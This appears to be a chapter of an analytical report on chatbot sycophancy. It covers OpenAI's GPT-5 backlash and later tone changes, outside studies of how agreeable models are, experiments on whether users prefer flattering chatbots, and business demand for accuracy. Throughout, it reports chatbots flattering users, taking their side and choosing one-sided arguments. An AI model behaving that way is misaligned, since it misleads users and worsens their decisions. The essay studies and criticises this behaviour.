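When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it immediately removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that complaints about GPT-5's colder persona forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. The older model returned as an option for paying subscribers.

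Altman told reporters that the company had assumed almost everyone would welcome a better model and hadn't considered how attached some people were to the old ones. He thought only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a particular model.

The backlash may not mean that people tried a more honest chatbot and disliked it, because they had several other reasons to be unhappy. OpenAI had taken away a familiar product without warning, and The Information reports that users also complained that GPT-5's abilities had improved less than they expected. Some users can't have been objecting to a lack of flattery, because they found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

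The complaints are better evidence about warmth than about agreement. A lunch seller who dislikes being told "No. You lose $2 on every lunch" might be happy with a reply that compliments the menu, explains the loss and suggests charging $14.

Customers who built their own products on OpenAI's models reacted differently. Altman said revenue from them roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. Platformer describes GPT-5 as clearly better at coding than earlier models, which probably mattered more to these customers than its conversational style.

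OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier. The Decoder reported that the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests counted as flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues later proposed a measure of excess praise that counts "good question" as flattery when the question is ordinary.

### Code Orange and code red

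In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

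This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought the less validating model had reduced usage, but weaker evidence that they were right, because Turley also blamed competition in the announcement, and the 5% goal doesn't show how much usage they thought GPT-5 had lost.

In the same month, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages ChatGPT from using language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI was therefore trying to limit one reason people return every day while asking its staff to increase the number who do. It could do both if the extra visits came from people who found ChatGPT useful, but the number of daily users also includes people who return because they rely on it emotionally.

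Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and said the changes would make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI also added "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky" to the personalities users could choose, which partly kept a promise it had made after the rollback.

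Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. Google then released Gemini 3, and at the start of December Altman declared a "code red". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he postponed several projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

The same memo called for better use of user signals, the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this method and could now use it to attract daily users.

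In the earlier example of mixed rewards, user approval had 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer scored 0.82 while the honest one scored 0.76. A sycophancy penalty of more than 0.06 would put the honest answer ahead again. If the company raised the weight on approval to 70%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.12. A company that relies more on user feedback therefore needs to penalise flattery more heavily, with a grader that can recognise subtle flattery.

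### Did warmth bring the growth back?

ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users in early 2026, short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. According to The Information, growth began to slow when GPT-5 launched. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again in 2026 thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and were better at workplace tasks.

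If the model became warmer and more capable at the same time, we can't tell which change brought people back, and the reason may have differed between users. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by giving randomly chosen users the new abilities with the old personality. Even if warmth was the main cause, the recovery wouldn't show that people wanted the model to agree with them more. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to accept users' mistaken beliefs, but companies can try to correct for this.

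The public figures don't show a dramatic recovery either. ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to a billion in August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). It had grown faster in the spring and summer of 2025, adding 200 million users in about four months while GPT-4o was still the default, though a popular image generator helped. It gained roughly 200 million more between August and December 2026, when OpenAI gave free users a better default model with unlimited text chats and released GPT-6. The growth rates are rough because the figures are rounded, but price and ability could easily have affected growth more than personality did.

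### ChatGPT's personality in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. The true number may have been several times higher, because Fortune assumed ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions.

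Some of these people were deeply attached to GPT-4o. One wrote that any model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Others complained that GPT-5.2 didn't understand them in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage this kind of relationship.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If about one in twelve users paid, as in December 2026, the figure would equal roughly 1% of subscribers. That is still a small share for a model whose removal had caused an outcry. Most subscribers either preferred the newer models or didn't care enough to change a setting. Some may have left GPT-4o because its successors had become warmer.

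OpenAI kept adjusting the newer models. The table covers changes to the default manner of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, which answer quickly, and of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later replaced them for many subscribers. It draws on OpenAI's announcements and on Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | How OpenAI described the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
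| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer "teaser-style" phrases |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More accurate and more personalised, with fewer gratuitous emoji |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, with fewer overlong answers |
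| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused, and readier to correct the user when agreement wouldn't be useful |

Between January and March, OpenAI seems to have been searching for a tone that people would accept. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, then more measured less than three weeks later. In March it conceded that the model could sound "cringe" because it was sometimes overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents the next version as a direct response to user feedback.

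Some of these changes could make ChatGPT either more or less truthful. Needless caveats waste the reader's time, but the lunch seller might learn from a good one that an estimate of local demand is only a guess. Customers who find caveats annoying may not distinguish the useful ones from the needless ones.

The "teaser-style" phrases included "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". An editor at TechRadar compared them to clickbait and thought they were meant to keep people in the conversation for as long as possible. OpenAI probably lost some messages per visit by cutting them, but the phrases irritated people, so removing them may have helped the business in the longer run. On the day of that update, Altman said he generally agreed with a user who had called "humanity" ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic, though he added that ChatGPT was also very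 smart.

ChatGPT still suggests what to do next. In OpenAI's example of a good answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tells a cyclist that it won't rain, then offers to watch the forecast and send an alert if it changes. The offer is useful to the cyclist and also gives ChatGPT another occasion to message them.

The May update may have made ChatGPT more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results on user profiles suggest that more personalisation could make ChatGPT more sycophantic unless OpenAI trained it not to be.

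The August update most clearly favours honesty. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol would offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", and later that month it clarified in the Model Spec how its models should handle false premises. Both statements describe what the company intended. The system card for the August models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports tests of factual errors, mental health and emotional reliance, but no sycophancy score like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.

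The closest test in the card measures emotional reliance in long simulated conversations with difficult users. GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its messages, and the model it replaced did so in 98.9%. OpenAI considered the two comparable and saw no increase in undesirable responses to real users. The result shows no progress on emotional reliance, but it is only indirect evidence about agreeableness, because a chatbot can encourage dependence without agreeing with anything false.

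OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October. Its *ChatGPT release notes* from mid-August to the end of October describe new features, such as interactive answers and shopping tools, but don't mention flattery.

### What outside researchers measured

A company's announcements can't establish whether chatbots in general became less agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann provide the broadest comparison. They sent the same 60 opening messages to the model people used in their main experiment and to 54 others from eight companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Each decision had two messages, from users who leaned opposite ways.

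Using both versions helps separate sycophancy from a model's own opinions. A model that favoured generosity would recommend sharing the money to both users, while a sycophantic one would give the generous user reasons to share it and the reluctant user reasons to keep it.

On average, the 54 models were about as sycophantic as the one in the main experiment. In its conversations with participants, that model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, this gap rose from 29 to 59 points, and the model became much more sycophantic than those on the market.

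In a May 2026 paper, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. This counts against the prediction that competition steadily makes chatbots more agreeable, but it also gives little support to the idea that competition had made them neutral by then.

This result and OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o can both be true, because they are based on different measures. GPT-5 could drop most of the lavish praise and still choose more arguments on the user's side. One company's improvement could also not show up in a comparison of 54 models.

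*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compares 11 models with human advisers. The researchers measured how often a response explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was "47% higher".

The 47% could be relative to the human baseline of 39%, which would put the models at about 57%, or it could mean 47 percentage points, which would put them at 86%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, which implies percentage points. The abstract's statement that models affirm users "50% more than humans do" therefore makes the gap sound much smaller than it was.

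But the rates leave out every response that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 responses counted. If 86% of those approved, the model explicitly approved in about a quarter of all its responses. The researchers report that their findings also held under broader definitions that included implicit approval.

The choice of human advisers matters too. They were newspaper-style columnists and Reddit users whose answers had received the most votes. They may be blunter than a friend, and readers may vote for blunt answers because they are entertaining.

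The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases. This selection set the rate at which humans cleared the writer to zero, so the models could only match it or look more lenient. Still, a model that sides with the user in half of such cases is not very useful as a second opinion.

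### Why the measures disagree

The lunch seller's possible answers show how much depends on the definition. Suppose the seller says the plan is sound and asks what the chatbot thinks. Four ways of measuring sycophancy would treat the answers differently:

| What the test looks for | "This is a brilliant plan" | The evasive answer | The true and warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
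| Explicit approval of the user's plan | Sycophantic | Left out of the count | Not sycophantic |
| More arguments for the user than against | Sycophantic | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| More praise than the user deserves | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Depends on how good the menu is |

All four tests detect blatant flattery, but only one detects the evasive answer. If a company replaced the flattering answer with the evasive one, its chatbot would score better on the other three tests, even though the seller would still lose $2 on every lunch.

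Tests also differ in the length of the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the 54 models on their first response to a single message, so they couldn't see whether a model that began with balanced advice would abandon it when the user objected. In Yao and colleagues' tests, post-training made models more likely to give way to objections.

It is difficult to rank companies by how agreeable their models are, since Gemini got opposite rankings on two benchmarks. Anthropic's models did slightly better than OpenAI's in the earlier tests of excess praise and user profiles. But the OpenAI model most affected by a user profile was GPT-4o Mini, which is much older and smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so that comparison is weak evidence about the two companies' current products.

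Companies' own scores can't settle whether chatbots became less agreeable, because each company can choose its test questions and grader. OpenAI cautions that even its scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, since it changes its policies, graders and data over time. For a fair comparison, an outside group would need to run the same tests on each new model, with long conversations and questions that the companies hadn't seen.

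### Honesty, warmth or acceptable agreement?

OpenAI made real progress on blatant flattery by training GPT-5 to avoid it, and accepted a colder product at first. Most of its later changes made the product warmer, and several came after users complained or growth slowed. The best evidence on subtler agreement covers the whole industry and shows no clear increase, but typical models still favour the user's side.

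This pattern fits Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that companies have settled near the level of agreement users like best. It fits a steady move towards honesty or flattery less well. The evidence for a deliberate target is much stronger for OpenAI than for its competitors, because journalists have reported its internal decisions in far more detail.

A company could reach this position for purely commercial reasons. Suppose the flattering company in the earlier subscription example removed its most obvious flattery, so that only 1% of subscribers noticed it each month instead of 5%. If the subtler flattery kept people subscribed just as well, the company's value per subscriber would rise from $86 to $126, compared with $100 for its honest competitor. The company could also truthfully report that its chatbot had become less sycophantic.

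## Do people choose the more agreeable chatbot?

About three quarters of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey thought users prefer sycophantic responses. OpenAI examined a similar question in tests on real customers before its April 2025 update but didn't publish the numbers. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to chatbots.

The results conflict. People discussing their own quarrels and worries tended to prefer a chatbot that took their side. People making economic decisions slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one, and many people answering factual questions stopped relying on a chatbot that always agreed with them.

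### Advice about people's own lives

In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Some used a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and the rest used one that disapproved. People rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

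The 13% is the rise in the average answer, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment ended before anyone could act on their answer, so it didn't measure how many people came back.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either supported or criticised the writer, and again they preferred support. In one experiment, people were more willing to return to the supportive adviser whether it wrote like a close friend or like a machine, so they weren't just responding to warmth. In the other, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but support raised the ratings in both groups.

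The live experiment, however, compared two extremes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes GPT-4o's hidden instructions. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The disapproving chatbot therefore condemned everybody, including people who had done nothing wrong. Some people may have preferred the approving chatbot because it judged them correctly.

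The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot to compare with. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 500 Americans described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's view, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone.

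When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. Since a majority chose the sycophantic chatbot, it would also have beaten either alternative head-to-head.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. People did prefer the sycophantic chatbot overall, but 45% wanted something else, and a company that offered only sycophantic chatbots would lose them to competitors.

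Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in conversations about politics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, rated its responses more highly and were more willing to use it again.

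Rathje's team also tried to separate the effects of different parts of sycophancy. The one-sided choice of facts was the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. This matters commercially because a company could in principle keep the validation and drop the one-sided facts that mislead people, as in the true and warm answer to the lunch seller.

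### Economic decisions and factual questions

Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra sycophancy. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill and dividing training time between two horses. Many of the decisions affected participants' earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two thirds of cases, they then talked to a chatbot for around three minutes before making their final decision, for a total of about 10,000 conversations.

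The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. In a random half of the conversations, they also gave it an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful and enjoyable it had been, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that for 1% of participants, one of these choices would take effect.

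| | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (average 3.5 out of 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (average 3.5 out of 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again (average 65%) | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The 1.5-point fall is small, and given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3-point loss to no change. Based on this estimate, though, extra sycophancy is very unlikely to have made people noticeably keener to return.

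Switching to the newer model affected people's preferences almost four times as much as the extra sycophancy did. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o differ in personality as well as ability, so we can't be sure why people preferred GPT-5.2. Still, a company trying to win over these participants would have gained much more by offering the newer model than by making the old one more sycophantic.

Since the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have liked a chatbot with no sycophancy at all.

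An older experiment found a much stronger dislike of agreement. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half could consult standard ChatGPT, and the other half had a custom version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use their chatbot for the first question but could ignore it afterwards. Of the 50 participants with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

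Probably fewer than 29 people trusted it. Suppose someone guesses that Napoleon died in March and the chatbot agrees. If they then submit "March", Carro counts them as following the chatbot, although they would have given the same answer without it. Sixteen of the people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout had never seen the correct answers, and 15 of those 16 said that its responses weren't reliable or accurate.

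Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement in this experiment was heavily exaggerated, and many participants realised that they were using an odd version of ChatGPT. Carro excluded 70 people, some because they hadn't followed the instructions and others because their chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The experiment shows that people will abandon a chatbot that is useless for the job they have been set, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to milder agreement.

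### Why do the experiments disagree?

These four experiments differed in what they asked people to discuss, what they compared and how they measured preference:

| What people discussed | Chatbots compared | Measure of preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past conflict of their own | One that always approved and one that always disapproved | Stated likelihood of using it again | The approving chatbot scored 13% higher |
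| A personal situation | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Which one they would like to go on talking to | 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot |
| 30 mostly economic decisions | Ordinary and extra sycophantic | Whether they wanted the same chatbot later, with a small chance that the choice would count | The ordinary chatbot did better by 1.5 points |
| Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT and one that always agreed | Whether they used and followed it on all three questions | 94% for ChatGPT, 58% for the agreeing chatbot |

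Much of the conflict could disappear if, as suggested earlier, people want only some agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments that their chatbots raised. In an average conversation, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the extra-sycophantic version. Now suppose that a user is happiest when 65% of the arguments support them, and likes a chatbot less the further it is from that figure:

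| Chatbot | Share of arguments that support the user | Distance from the user's favourite level |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns the user | 10% | 55 points |
| Neutral | 50% | 15 points |
| Ordinary | 62% | 3 points |
| Extra sycophantic | 77% | 12 points |
| Approves of everything | 95% | 30 points |

This user would prefer a chatbot that approves of everything to one that condemns them, the extra-sycophantic chatbot to the neutral one, and the ordinary chatbot to the extra-sycophantic one. A single taste could therefore produce all three results, although the favourite level of 65% and the figures for the most extreme chatbots are invented.

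If most users are like this, market pressure could prevent another fiasco like OpenAI's April 2025 update without ever producing a neutral chatbot.

The difference in topics could explain the conflict instead. People who ask about a quarrel are asking about their own character, but few would feel insulted by advice on how to divide training time between two horses. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could also earn more by deciding well, which may have made them less tolerant of slanted advice.

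When the same participants could say which decisions they most wanted to discuss with a chatbot, they preferred complex decisions and those with a correct answer to moral or strategic ones. They also tended to pick the decisions on which they later found the chatbot useful. This suggests they mainly wanted information. However, Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is at stake.

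Personal advice is a sizable part of the market, though. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. A company that sells a single chatbot for everything has to satisfy the same user when they want sympathy about a breakup and when they want a correct tax calculation.

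None of these experiments tested the same range of chatbots, from critical to fawning, on both quarrels and investments, so we can't tell from them whether the topic or how agreeable the chatbot is matters more.

### Are people's answers a good guide to what they would do?

People give up nothing by rating a chatbot highly. The 1% chance in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave participants a reason to answer honestly, but the worst outcome they faced was one three-minute conversation with a chatbot they liked less. Carro observed what people did, but only during a session of less than half an hour.

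What people say they want can also be a poor guide to what they choose. In another part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support from a chatbot or from someone close to them. They valued emotional support much more when it came from a person, but valued practical advice about equally from either source. A company relying on this survey might build a plain, informative chatbot. But when other participants tried three chatbots, most chose the sycophantic one, largely because it made them feel understood.

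The novelty of flattery could also wear off, so a single conversation might exaggerate its appeal. To test this, the same researchers recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week experiment. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A control group had no chatbot.

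People who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral or challenging ones. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. These advantages lasted all three weeks. The feeling of being understood grew over time, and faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, although neither had access to earlier conversations.

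The experiment lasted three weeks, which is long enough to rule out the idea that people tire of agreement after a few conversations but too short to show what happens when advice goes wrong. A lunch seller who started trading on the first day might still have been blaming the losses on a slow start when the experiment ended.

The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about whether people leave a chatbot that challenges them. About 16% of participants with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 conversations, and the share didn't differ significantly between the three versions. If people had found the challenging chatbot unpleasant enough to leave, more of its users should have dropped out. But participants were earning about $12 an hour and would get a $10 bonus for finishing, whereas ordinary users lose no money by closing the app.

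Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, by contrast, suggests that people may be more likely to stay with an agreeable chatbot. Participants who saw random examples, which often contradicted their guesses, were the most likely to solve the puzzle but also the most likely to leave early. Of this group, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot picked examples that confirmed their guesses. The difference could have other causes, and the researchers weren't studying retention.

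### Can users tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

In the earlier subscription example, flattery was profitable only if few subscribers noticed it. The experiments suggest that people are more suspicious of agreement when it comes with compliments.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either kept a balanced position or shifted towards the participant's opinion, and it either complimented the participant or used a neutral tone. Shifting towards the participant's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and trustworthy, but made the complimentary one seem less so. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when they see several together.

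The experiment was fairly small, with about 56 people in each group, and it measured trust without asking anyone to choose between chatbots. But the imagined Reddit dilemmas produced a similar pattern. Supportive replies raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when written in a warm, personal style.

This gives companies more reason to favor subtle agreement over open flattery. "You're a born entrepreneur" might make the lunch seller suspicious, but "Offices are a sensible market, and demand for home-cooked food is growing" sounds like analysis, even if the chatbot chose those points because they support the plan.

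People may even mistake agreement for objectivity. Participants who discussed their conflicts with the approving chatbot called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", and mentioned objectivity about as often as participants whose chatbot disapproved. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts this kind of mistake.

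Noticing sycophancy doesn't always make people dislike it, though. At the end of the three-week experiment, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched its design. They could tell that the sycophantic chatbot was on their side but still found it more helpful.

Outside the laboratory, some users test their chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. People described several methods:

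- They submitted ideas that they knew were bad. One person who was relying on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed weak business logic and found that it supported everything.
- They asked the same question in different ways, or pretended to be somebody else, to see whether the answer changed.
- They gave the same request to Claude or Gemini and compared the criticism.
- They watched for stock praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of an answer.

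Some of them switched to a competitor, including one who was pleased when Grok called an offensive joke rude. Many others wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or learned to skip the compliments. OpenAI loses the customers who switch, but those who fix the problem themselves by writing better instructions may go on paying.

The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some people who had experienced trauma or isolation said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them. The percentages are rough because they come from counting words. The researchers found the posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the study doesn't show how many ordinary users have noticed sycophancy.

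### Do users notice what agreement costs them?

Users can recognise that a chatbot is agreeable without realising that its advice has harmed them. In Carro's experiment, half of the participants saw the correct answer after each question. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers but not for those who didn't. Each of these groups had only about 25 people, so the comparison is weak, but it fits the economists' view that misleading customers is riskier for a seller when they learn the truth.

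Most personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer. After discussing their conflicts with the approving chatbot, people rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who used the disapproving chatbot did, and they were 10% less willing to make amends. If a friendship then ended, they would probably blame the friend. Some of them may have been in the right, so we can't treat the whole difference as harm.

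The three-week experiment found a harm that would be even harder to trace. People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. Someone who finds time with friends a little less satisfying has no obvious reason to cancel a chatbot subscription, and might use the chatbot more.

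In the number puzzle, people felt confident even after poor help. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, first at the start and again after two more sequences. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points with unmodified GPT-5.1 and fell by 56.8 points with random examples, although far more people found the rule with random examples than the very few who did with GPT-5.1. If customers judge a chatbot by how sure they feel after using it, they will choose one that taught them less.

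Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. On decisions with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than people without one, even though it favoured their side. It also pulled people away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it raised points they had overlooked. Using an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot can therefore be better than deciding alone, and customers who come back to it aren't necessarily making a mistake.

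Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of its tendency to move people away from their initial leanings. It also seems to have reduced how much the chatbot improved their accuracy, though that difference wasn't always statistically significant. Yet people felt more certain of their decisions than they did after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They rated the extra-sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, so some of them may have sensed that they were getting less out of it. A company might not notice such a small drop.

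### What has nobody measured?

None of these experiments involved people paying for a chatbot. Researchers paid the participants, chose the topics and usually decided how long the conversations lasted. The studies can show which chatbot people prefer, but not whether they would pay $20 a month for it or keep using it after a competitor releases a model that is better at coding.

They also didn't measure switching between companies. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have saved conversations there and be used to how it responds, so they might put up with more flattery, or more bluntness, than a participant who has just tried three unlabelled chatbots. The Reddit study includes people who say they switched, but it doesn't show how many stayed.

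No one has followed users long enough to see whether they change their minds after acting on bad advice. Almost all the participants were American, and people elsewhere may expect different things from an adviser.

The required sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two retention rates both close to *p*, a researcher needs roughly 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people in each group. In the subscription example, flattery raised monthly retention from 90% to 93% among people who didn't notice it. To detect that increase, a researcher would need about 1,400 subscribers for each version of the chatbot. If flattery raised retention only to 91%, the researcher would need about 14,000 for each.

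The three-week experiment had about 340 people in each group. A company with 100 million subscribers could run the larger test on 0.03% of them.

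## Where does accuracy sell?

Unlike the participants in the experiments on sycophancy, businesses pay for the AI they use. They spent $177 billion deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Many of these customers can check the output and lose money when it is wrong, so they provide the best evidence that accuracy sells.

### Programmers and other business customers

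Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that none of it came from advertising. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

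Anthropic did this with a fairly small public audience. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% would use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet in April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*. OpenAI lost business to a company that was better known for code, despite having nearly seven times as many users.

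Coding customers usually discover errors quickly, and small differences in reliability compound when a model works through a long job by itself. Suppose a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 82%. A customer might pay twice as much for the second model even though the two seem almost equally good in a short chat.

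It is harder to say which company leads the business market, because two of the main surveys come from investors in the competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers for *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). In each survey, the company that the investor had backed came first.

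Two other sources have no such stake that we know of. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a survey by Enterprise Technology Research, a market research firm. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells expense-management software.

| Source | Date | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues (Anthropic investor) | December 2025 | Share of business spending on language models | 27% | 40% |
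| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI investor) | January 2026 | Share of large companies using its models in production | 78% | 44% |
| Enterprise Technology Research, via SaaStr | March 2026 | Share of businesses using it and planning to continue | 56% | 48% |
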